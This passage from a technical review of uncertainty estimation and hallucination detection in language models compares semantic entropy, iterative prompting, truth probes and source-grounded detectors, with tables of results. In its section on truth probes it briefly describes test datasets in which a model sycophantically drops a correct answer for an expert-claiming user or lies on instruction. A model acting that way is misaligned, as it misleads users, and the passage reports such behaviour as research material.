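Both studies used questions from MAQA, and three instruction-tuned models appear in both. The table compares their results for semantic entropy. The first two columns of figures show concordance with epistemic uncertainty, and the last two show AUROC for wrong answers.

| Model | TriviaQA: epistemic uncertainty | MAQA*: epistemic uncertainty | One answer: correctness | Several answers: correctness |
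|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.804 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.767 | 0.761 |

The questions and prompts differ somewhat, but the gap most likely arises because the two papers judge the estimator by different standards. If a model always says "oxygen" and the estimator reports low uncertainty, Goloburda and colleagues count this as a success because the answer is correct, while Tomov and colleagues count it as a failure because the model is far from the true distribution.

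Correctness is the better standard for catching errors, because a reviewer wants to know whether an answer is wrong, not whether the model gives other valid answers often enough. Distance from a true distribution matters when the mix of answers has consequences. For example, a system that advises thousands of patients should perhaps not recommend the same medicine to all of them, though Wikipedia counts would be a questionable way to choose the mix. The near-chance results on MAQA* therefore overstate how badly semantic entropy detects errors. However, the results for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 show that it can perform poorly even by the standard of correctness, and that the problem may be worse for models that know more.

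### Giving the model a hint

Several remedies use information that the answer distribution lacks. Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed one in 2024, now usually called iterative prompting. It involves adding a possible answer to the prompt, repeating the question and checking whether the reply changes. A model that has learned the correct answers should ignore the hint, while one that hasn't should copy it.

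The score is the mutual information between successive replies. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often. If its second reply doesn't depend on the first, each of the four pairs AA, AB, BA and BB has probability 0.25, and the mutual information is zero. If the second reply always copies the first, only AA and BB occur, and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The method can therefore distinguish two cases that have the same semantic entropy.

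In practice, it was only slightly better than semantic entropy on MAQA* and no better on AmbigQA*. Tomov and colleagues point to research on conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, which suggests that models don't respond to hints as the method assumes. A model may copy a hint simply because it is in the prompt, even when it would answer correctly without it.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested a similar idea on ordinary text. If the text states that Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden, a model should predict "Sweden" when the sentence is repeated. If the text contains "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", the model should still give some probability to "lakes" when the sentence is repeated, because both endings are valid. The method inserts each likely next word into the text, repeats the passage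 and takes the lowest resulting entropy. On Wikipedia, it separated the two kinds of uncertainty with an AUROC of about 0.70 for LLaMA models, compared with about 0.55 for plain entropy. It failed on the Pythia models, which seemed to repeat whatever was in the text.

### Labels from a stronger model

The same researchers got better results by training linear probes on a small model's activations to predict whether its uncertainty was epistemic. To label the examples, they took tokens where the small model was uncertain and treated the uncertainty as epistemic if a larger model was nearly certain of the next token. They compared tokens with similar entropy, so a probe couldn't succeed just by measuring entropy.

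The probes were almost perfect on Wikipedia text. They also worked well on code, foreign-language text and forum posts without further training. This is some of the best evidence that an uncertainty method can carry over to different kinds of text, and it comes from free text rather than quiz questions.

However, the labels reflect which tokens a larger model can predict confidently, and those predictions are not always true. If the larger model assigns high probability to a popular mistake, the probe learns to mark that token as knowable. The strongest available model also has no stronger model to supply its labels, though a probe on a smaller model could still be useful. Ahdritz and colleagues report that their classifiers still miss too many cases for practical use on realistic data, where the two kinds of token are not equally common.

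Comparing answers across models is also a promising check for confident errors. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), models disagree with each other more on wrong answers precisely when the samples from each model agree. This comparison doesn't solve the problem of questions with several right answers, on which the ensemble of three models was close to chance.

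### Training on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to predict two independent answers to the same question. Suppose the model has learned that only one of A and B is right, but not which, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The two answers must then match, so it should give AA and BB 0.5 each. If it has learned that both are right and equally common, it should give AA, AB, BA and BB 0.25 each. The pair probabilities therefore distinguish the two cases, while the probabilities for a single answer are the same in both.

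Predicting pairs of answers avoids the non-identifiability result without relying on how a model reacts to hints, and it has the clearest theoretical basis of the remedies. It is also the hardest to apply to existing models, because developers would need training data with at least two independent answers to many questions, which web text rarely contains. The predictions would also have to be accurate on new questions, so distribution shift could still cause errors.

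### Recognising ambiguous questions

When the wording of a question is ambiguous, a system can clarify it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, give the example of the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. Their method generates clarified versions of a question and compares the answers. Disagreement between versions indicates ambiguity, while uncertainty that remains within each version indicates missing knowledge. The method can't help with the type 2 diabetes question if several medicines are still reasonable after every clarification.

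Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, instead trained a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. They then trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and combined them as

(1 − a) × unambiguous predictor + a × ambiguous predictor.

The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B with and without this signal. "Given labels" means the system used ready-made ambiguity labels instead of the classifier's estimates. People wrote these labels for AmbigQA, and a Qwen model produced them for TriviaQA.

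| Score | AmbigQA: alone | With estimates | With given labels | TriviaQA: alone | With estimates | With given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| Six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gain for semantic entropy is large, but ambiguity probably explains only part of it. On TriviaQA, the classifier's ambiguity estimates raised iterative prompting from 0.204 to 0.568, while the given labels slightly lowered it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the classifier, which uses several features of the model's answers, also detects signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. When the researchers combined all six scores, the estimates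 added only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA.

The method also needs questions labelled for ambiguity, which may not exist for a new subject. The researchers chose their predictors' settings using the same questions that produced the final AmbigQA and TriviaQA results, so those figures may be somewhat too high.

Asking for every right answer may be simpler when the list is short. For example, a request for all three parts of the fire triangle has one correct list, so a knowledgeable model should give the same list each time. Yang, Yoo and Lee tested models this way. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that, in that study, entropy and agreement among replies remained robust on questions with several answers, while stated confidence got worse. This approach doesn't extend to requests for a joke or story, because nobody can list every good one.

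### Ten stories for every prompt

In creative writing, researchers can compare a model's variety with that of human writers. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, used 500 story prompts from an online forum, each with ten human-written stories. Four language models each wrote ten stories per prompt under each of five sampling methods, for a total of 100,000 stories. The researchers measured how much each set of ten stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They plotted these three measures for all the prompts and compared the region covered by the human stories with each model's region.

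Gemma-2B had the highest overlap, at 0.434 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The two base models covered about half the volume of the human region on average, and the two instruction-tuned models covered 1.7 times as much. Four models are too few to show whether size matters, and the largest had only eight billion parameters. The correlation between size and overlap was 0.40 (p = 0.60).

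The overlap is also a limited test of uncertainty. It compares the range of variety across all prompts, so a model could score well while varying most on the prompts where people vary least. The researchers attribute between 39% and 72% of the variation in their measurements to the choice of sampling method. They call this share epistemic, but it isn't epistemic in the sense used by Tomov and colleagues, because changing the sampling method doesn't change what the model has learned. Since no story counts as wrong, the comparison also can't show whether an uncertainty score detects errors.

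## Truth probes trained on short statements and applied to long text

Semantic entropy uses only a model's answers, while a probe uses the model's activations, which may hold information that the answers lack. Researchers have trained many probes on short true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", in the hope that the probes will also detect falsehoods in text that nobody has checked.

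### From labelled sentences to a direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe. They take 1,594 sentences that each place a city in a country, half of them true, and feed them to Llama-3.1-8B. At the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence, they record the activations, a list h of 4,096 numbers at each layer. They subtract the average list μ and fit weights w on 70% of the sentences so that

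P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

is close to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, usually called a truth direction. An even simpler version, the mass-mean probe, uses the average activations of the true sentences minus those of the false ones as its direction.

A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always separate about 1,100 training sentences into two groups, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on those sentences is not evidence that it detects truth. It has to be tested on new sentences, and new sentences from the same list still share the form and subject of the training sentences.

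A probe of this kind also judges sentences that someone else wrote. Using it to catch a model's own errors assumes that the model's activations distinguish a false sentence the same way whether the model writes or reads it.

### Early results and the negation test

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a model's activations to separate true sentences from false ones. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without truth labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". If the probe gives these texts the probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimises

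(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Truth is only one property that satisfies this formula. In most pairs, exactly one text matches popular opinion, so a probe that tracked popular opinion would do just as well. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Vicidomini (2026) has to settle the same question in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, for an axis computed from differences between paired true and false sentences.

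Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a linear direction was enough to separate true from false sentences, and that it also worked on other topics and sentence structures.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negated sentences, and the classifiers failed. This could happen if a probe learned only whether the city and country in a sentence match. Such a probe would classify every plain sentence correctly but get every negated sentence wrong. For example, it would mark "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia don't match, even though the sentence is true.

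Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that models encode truth along two directions. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the part of the activations that depends on truth is

t·g + t·s·p,

where g is a general truth direction and p is one whose meaning flips with negation. In plain sentences this equals t(g + p), so a probe trained on them points along g + p. In negated sentences it equals t(g − p). If g and p are at right angles, the probe's score there is

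t(|g|² − |p|²).

When p is longer than g, the score has the wrong sign, so the probe labels true statements false and false statements true. A classifier trained on both kinds of sentence can isolate g. *Truth is Universal* reports that this works in several models, with 94% accuracy on simple statements and about the same on lies in more realistic scenarios.

Poulis and colleagues repeated the test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, p accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and g for about 10%. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on plain sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, as the formula predicts. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, g dominated, and a probe trained only on plain sentences also classified negated ones well.

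At least in this case, reading a later layer avoids the problem that Levinstein and Herrmann found. But someone who tested only on plain sentences would have had no reason to use a layer later than layer 4.

### One truth direction or many

Besides negation, which changes a single word, Poulis and colleagues tested sentences that require the same facts and a little more reasoning, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on plain sentences did much worse on these. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction.

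Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. But at one late layer, a probe trained on single-operation sums averaged 0.96 on the simple factual sentences, so it detected something common to both subjects. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the drop in performance. The four models tested had at most nine billion parameters.

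Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethical conduct. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two datasets about lying.

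In one of these datasets, which covers sycophancy, the model answers a science question and then changes its answer when a user who claims expertise prefers another. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction.

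That reading seems too generous. The second dataset counts true statements as lies, so a perfect truth detector would have an AUROC of 0 on it. A probe that succeeds on both this dataset and ordinary facts must respond to something other than truth, perhaps whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for. Such a probe could be useful for catching dishonesty, but a reader couldn't use it to tell whether a sentence is true.

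Ying and colleagues can also account for which probes transfer. For two probes with weights a and b, they compute

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This measure predicted AUROC on new data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle between the directions. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the two probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect there, so a probe that correlates strongly with it must also do well. Computing the measure requires labels from the new domain, so it can't warn anyone in advance about text without labels.

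### Probes for a model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in answers that the models had written freely. They count any error a model makes as a hallucination. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer reply about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, reading those tokens instead of the last one raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on token probabilities reached 0.75.

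Such a probe can do more than detect hard questions. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose considerably on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one. A scorer based only on a question's difficulty, like the one Xia and colleagues simulated, could not choose among the answers because it would give them all the same score.

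Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on ten datasets. Probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, for instance among three sets of factual questions or three tests of common-sense reasoning. Between other tasks, most results were still above 0.5 but rarely beat the token probabilities, which need no training.

Even these scores may overstate how well the probes transfer. The researchers scored transfer as the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.20, would count as 0.80. This suits their question of whether the same direction carries information in both tasks, but a user without labels for the new task wouldn't know to reverse the ranking.

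*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for newer models. It fits probes on 256 labelled answers from one benchmark and applies them to three others. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, followed by that of a mass-mean probe, both for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | SuperGPQA (graduate level) | TriviaQA |
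|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.66 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.50 / 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

The neural network fitted on trivia scored exactly 0.50 everywhere else, which suggests that it gave every answer the same rating. The mass-mean probe fitted on the same answers lost no performance on two of the three benchmarks. Both methods used the same model, so whether a truth signal transfers depends partly on how it is extracted.

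Averaged over three models, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.79 on the benchmark it was fitted on to 0.65 on the others, while the mass-mean probe's fell from 0.73 to 0.70. A developer who compared the two only on questions from the benchmark used for fitting would pick the one that transfers worse. The probe figures come from a single run, but the neural network's AUROC dropped by about ten points or more in all three models.

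### Labels for names, dates and citations in long answers

The probes discussed so far judge one sentence or one answer at a time, but a long reply mixes true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built training data for this case in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They target hallucinated entities, meaning names, dates, numbers, citations and similar details that are invented or wrong in context.

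Obeso and colleagues collected over 20,000 prompts that call for detailed facts, such as biographies, legal cases and requests for references, and had each model write long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. They counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations, so an accurate but obscure detail can count as one. They discarded any entity that didn't match the answer word for word, because the labelling model sometimes invented text.

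A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it examined. At those rates, given 20 false and 80 correct entities, it would flag about 16 of the false ones and 13 of the correct ones.

The probe is as simple as the ones for short sentences. It uses activations from near the end of the network to estimate the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because often only a few of them are wrong, such as the last digits of a year. The user sees the scores while the model is still writing.

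The table shows AUROC for two Llama models. These probes were trained on long answers with some trivia mixed in. The training data included neither MATH nor HealthBench, which contains medical questions.

| Test set | 8B: token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | 70B: token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
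| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| MATH (solutions) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

For the smaller model, token entropy was slightly better than the linear probe on trivia but much worse on long answers, so the ranking of methods on trivia was wrong for long text. The probe's performance did not drop on medical questions, which is good evidence that it can handle new subjects within long text.

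The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they differed in meaning. But at nearly every step a biography can continue in several correct ways, so the continuations can differ in meaning without any of them being wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had instead written a question for each claim, which narrows the range of valid replies. That version might have done better, though it takes more computation.

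A stronger probe, trained together with small adjustments to the model's weights (LoRA), reached 0.90 on LongFact for the 70-billion-parameter model. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported entities, it caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 5 false and 45 correct entities, it would flag three or four of the false ones and four or five of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production. When they used such probes to make a model decline doubtful questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

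Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes also worked on text from other models, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. All the probes did better on text from smaller models, and probes in larger models did better overall. The researchers suggest that a small model may lack the information needed to check what a larger one writes. If so, a probe's score depends more on whether the model reading the text has information about a detail than on how uncertain the model that wrote it was.

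The result on mathematics is harder to interpret because solution length could account for some of the apparent transfer. Solutions contain no entities to check, so the researchers scored each one by its highest-scoring token. A longer solution has more chances to contain a high score, and Braun and colleagues found that wrong answers were longer than right ones on all four of their benchmarks.

### From short answers to long ones, and back

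Obeso and colleagues also trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short trivia answers alone or long answers alone, and tested both kinds of probe on both kinds of text. They used several training set sizes, with three runs for each.

The most direct evidence on whether a probe developed on short answers works on long text comes from comparing probes trained on trivia with probes trained on long answers. When tested on trivia, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. When tested on long answers, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than those trained on long answers, and training on more trivia did not close the gap.

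A loss of 0.10 removes most of the reason to use a probe. The linear probe in the table above has an AUROC of 0.85 on LongFact. If a probe trained only on long answers does about as well, the one trained on trivia would be near 0.75. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated words were under the model's own probabilities, scored 0.76 on the same test without any training. The trivia probe still beats chance, much as Orgad and colleagues found between tasks, but it no longer improves on the token probabilities.

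Differences other than length may explain the gap. The trivia set contained only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five, so the probe was never trained on questions that the model got right only some of the time. The long answers also contain many more kinds of detail. The same pipeline labelled the long text for both training and testing, so a probe trained on those labels could score higher by reproducing the pipeline's mistakes, which the trivia probe had no chance to learn. A test on long answers labelled by people would show how much of the gap remains.

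The direction of the gap matters more than its cause for choosing training data. Checking long answers is expensive, but probes trained on them handled short answers nearly as well, and labelled answers from one model can be used to train a probe for another. For a probe on Mistral-Small-24B, training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own changed the results by at most 0.02.

### A score built from words of doubt

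Braun and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use correctness labels. They start from published lists of words that express doubt, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and words that express certainty, such as "doubtless". For each word, they compute the direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later in the text. They sort the words into four groups (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty) and subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction in each group. They then adjust the four resulting directions to be at right angles to each other and call the space they span the U-Space.

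The method is designed for models that reason at length before answering. It measures how strongly the activations point towards doubt at the moment when the reasoning ends, and multiplies this by the average token entropy during the reasoning:

uncertainty = alignment with doubt × average entropy.

Length complicates any test of such scores because a model tends to write more when it struggles. Braun and colleagues also sorted the answers into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows averages over three models and four benchmarks. The last three rows average the probe results that the paper lists for each model.

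| Score | AUROC | AUROC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Space score | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Neural-network probe, same benchmark | 0.785 | 0.745 |
| Neural-network probe, other benchmarks | 0.651 | 0.623 |
| Mass-mean probe, other benchmarks | 0.701 | 0.643 |

Counting tokens worked better than semantic entropy, but not when the answers compared were of similar length. The U-Space score worked nearly as well under this control as without it, and it beat probes fitted on other benchmarks. A probe fitted on the matching benchmark did better than U-Space, so labels help when they match the task.

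The U-Space score's advantage over plain token entropy is only about 0.035, and it varies between models. Without length control, the score did worse on Magistral than answer length (0.657 against 0.678). However, the score doesn't depend on the model writing words of doubt. On Gemma reasoning that contained none of the listed words, its AUROC was as high as on the full set.

Because the directions come from words that express doubt, the score is closer to stated confidence than to a truth probe, and it can likewise miss confident hallucinations. All four benchmarks have answers that a program or a reference list can check, so the results show only that the method transfers between controlled tasks. Nobody has yet shown that it transfers to long factual answers like those that Obeso and colleagues collected.

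### What the short sentences can establish

A probe's success on short sentences shows that one layer of one model contains something that separates those true sentences from those false ones. Each further test can rule out one alternative explanation, but no set of sentences can rule out all of them. For example, tests on negated sentences ruled out a simple match between city and country as the explanation for the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while probes from the early layers failed those tests.

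Understanding why models would represent truth could help narrow down what truth probes detect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer trained on sequences that contain two invented facts, either both true or both random. The second fact is predictable only if the first is true, so tracking whether the first is true improves prediction. The network learned to do this, and a truth direction appeared in its activations. If large models acquire their truth directions in the same way, those directions mark text in which accurate statements are likely to follow. That is a good guide to truth in an encyclopedia, but a probe might give a similar reading on fluent, consistent fiction.

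When Ying and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along specialised truth directions, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. Llama may therefore hardly depend on the general direction, just as Pythia's predictions hardly depended on the entropy axis. A monitor that reads the general direction would need the same repeated checks.

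## Detectors that check text against a source document

Truth probes evaluate a sentence without comparing it to a source. Other detectors check whether a document supports a text, such as whether a news article supports its summary, or whether search results support the answer a model wrote from them. Many of these detectors don't use the internal states of the model that wrote the text.

Support differs from truth because a statement can be true but missing from the document, or can match a document that is mistaken (Belikova and Rykov, 2026, *Mycelium*). Only support counts in this task, so a hallucination is any content that the document does not support.

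### Errors planted by rule

Labelling real summaries is slow because someone has to read each article closely. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, therefore used a program to generate training examples for a detector called FactCC. They took sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Sentences that were unchanged, or only translated into another language and back, counted as supported. To create unsupported sentences, the program swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". This produced about a million examples, half of them unsupported, with almost no manual work.

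The researchers hand-labelled 503 sentences from the output of real summarisers as a test set. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%. FactCC reached 74%. The same network reached only 52% when trained on existing datasets for two related tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence.

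Planted errors were useful, but some were too easy to detect. One swap turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks odd even to someone who hasn't read the article. By contrast, a real summariser described Nyia Parler as a quadriplegic man left in the woods, when the article says she is the man's mother. A detector can catch that mistake only by checking the summary against the article. Most of FactCC's failures involved common-sense errors in the summaries, which are hard to generate with rules.

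### How real summarisers err

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured how much this mismatch matters. They trained three detector designs on errors planted using FactCC's method. They also trained the designs on a second kind of planted error, taken from a paraphrasing program's tenth-best output, which is more likely to be wrong than its best. They did this for the CNN and Daily Mail articles and for XSum, a set of BBC articles whose first sentences serve as summaries. The table gives the range of accuracy across the designs.

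| Training errors | CNN/Daily Mail: new planted errors | Real summaries | XSum: new planted errors | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and negations | 95–96% | 72–77% | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| Poor paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 96–98% | 52–54% |

On XSum, detectors that were almost perfect on planted errors performed close to chance on real ones. Testing only on planted errors would have shown no difference between the two sets of articles.

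Goyal and Durrett examined the mistakes by hand to find out why. On XSum, in 60% of its errors, BART, then a leading summariser, added information that was not in the article. They suspect that BART learned this from its training data, because an earlier study had found unsupported content in about three quarters of XSum's reference summaries. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, only 14% of the summaries contained errors, and most of these came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapping names rarely produces either kind of error.

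Training on 2,000 real XSum summaries with human labels raised balanced accuracy on XSum to 79% for the best design, which learned from the exact words that annotators had marked. But on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the best detector trained on these labels reached only 56%, well below the 77% reached by training on errors planted in that kind of article. Matching the kind of article can therefore matter more than training on natural errors.

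A detector's accuracy can also depend on the age of the summariser it checks. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the detectors' balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower on average for the newest summarisers than for the oldest, whose mistakes were often obvious. One detector, QAFactEval, fell from 80%, the best of nine, to 62%, the fifth best. The oldest systems had written 70% of the test summaries, so a single average mostly measured success on errors that newer systems no longer made. On XSum, accuracy did not decline steadily with newer summarisers.

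All these summarisers are now obsolete, and the exact figures matter only as history.

### Removing evidence from the document

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a detector that was trained largely on synthetic data and still worked on real text. To make that data, the researchers mostly changed the document rather than the claim.

Suppose the claim is that Anna is older than her brother. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only when combined, such as "Anna was born in 1970" and "Her brother was born in 1974", and then a passage that includes both and so supports the claim. To create an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes a new passage without one of the two sentences, and a further check confirms that the claim no longer follows. Because the same claim appears once as supported and once as unsupported, the detector can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. It has to read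 the passage and combine facts from different places in it.

A second method starts from real articles. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence. The researchers then delete the section's sentences one at a time, checking after each deletion which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. This keeps the documents similar to those the detector will check in use.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples, which the researchers combined with 21,000 from an existing dataset on whether one text implies another. They tested the detector on ten datasets with human labels. Nearly all the claims were real model outputs with no deliberately inserted errors.

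| Detector | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% |
| AlignScore, the best earlier specialised detector | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck without the synthetic data | 59.9% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the synthetic data carried over, because it comes from the same network on the same tests. Scores varied widely around the average, though. MiniCheck reached 86% on one dataset but 59% on answers to expert-written questions, where GPT-4 did no better.

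It is less certain which feature of the data made the difference. The researchers also built simpler versions, in which GPT-4 wrote supporting and unsupporting documents directly or inserted errors into summaries. Detectors trained on these did badly, one worse than chance, but the researchers tested them on the more careful synthetic data and not on real outputs. MiniCheck also used a newer network than FactCC, which may explain part of the gain. Pairing one claim with two documents probably explains part of it too, because it removes the most obvious shortcut in FactCC's data.

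### Planted errors since 2025

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by the origin of their errors. Natural errors occur when a model does its normal task. Semi-natural errors occur when a model works under conditions that make mistakes likely, such as answering a question without the passage it needs. Synthetic errors are planted in the text. Recent results differ on how much worse detectors perform on natural errors than on planted ones.

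*HalluPeer* (2026) has the most favourable result. It trained detectors on errors planted in peer reviews from one conference and tested them on 1,161 reviews from another, in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. The best detector caught all 20, though with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as about 86%. Its false alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to the other reviews, it would raise roughly 250 false alarms, or about twelve for each real error. Such a detector could still narrow down what a person has to read.

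In the related task of checking whether references exist and are correct, *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the false references made by altering real ones and 66% of those that language models had invented. The paper calls these rates comparable, but GPT-5.1 missed the invented references more than twice as often (34% against 15%).

The type of planted error can matter as much as whether an error is planted or natural. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the overall meaning of an answer with that of its source. When the researchers created errors by swapping answers between questions, the detectors raised no false alarms. On HaluEval, a benchmark of subtler errors, they flagged every correct answer as a hallucination. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic too, because a model wrote its false answers on purpose. By that classification,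 the results compare crude planted errors with subtle ones, although the paper presents them as a contrast between synthetic and real hallucinations.

The HalluPeer researchers also checked whether their detectors relied on traces of the model that had planted the errors. When two other models inserted the errors in the test set, the detectors' scores barely changed. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) reports that errors from a fixed generator follow patterns that gradually become easy for the detector, which limits further improvement. It proposes training the generator and the detector together so that the errors keep changing.

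### A task-type shortcut in RAGTruth

A test can be unsound even when its errors occur naturally. RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, in which people marked every unsupported passage. The models answered questions from web passages, summarised news, or described a business from a structured record of its address, opening hours and reviews, a task called data-to-text.

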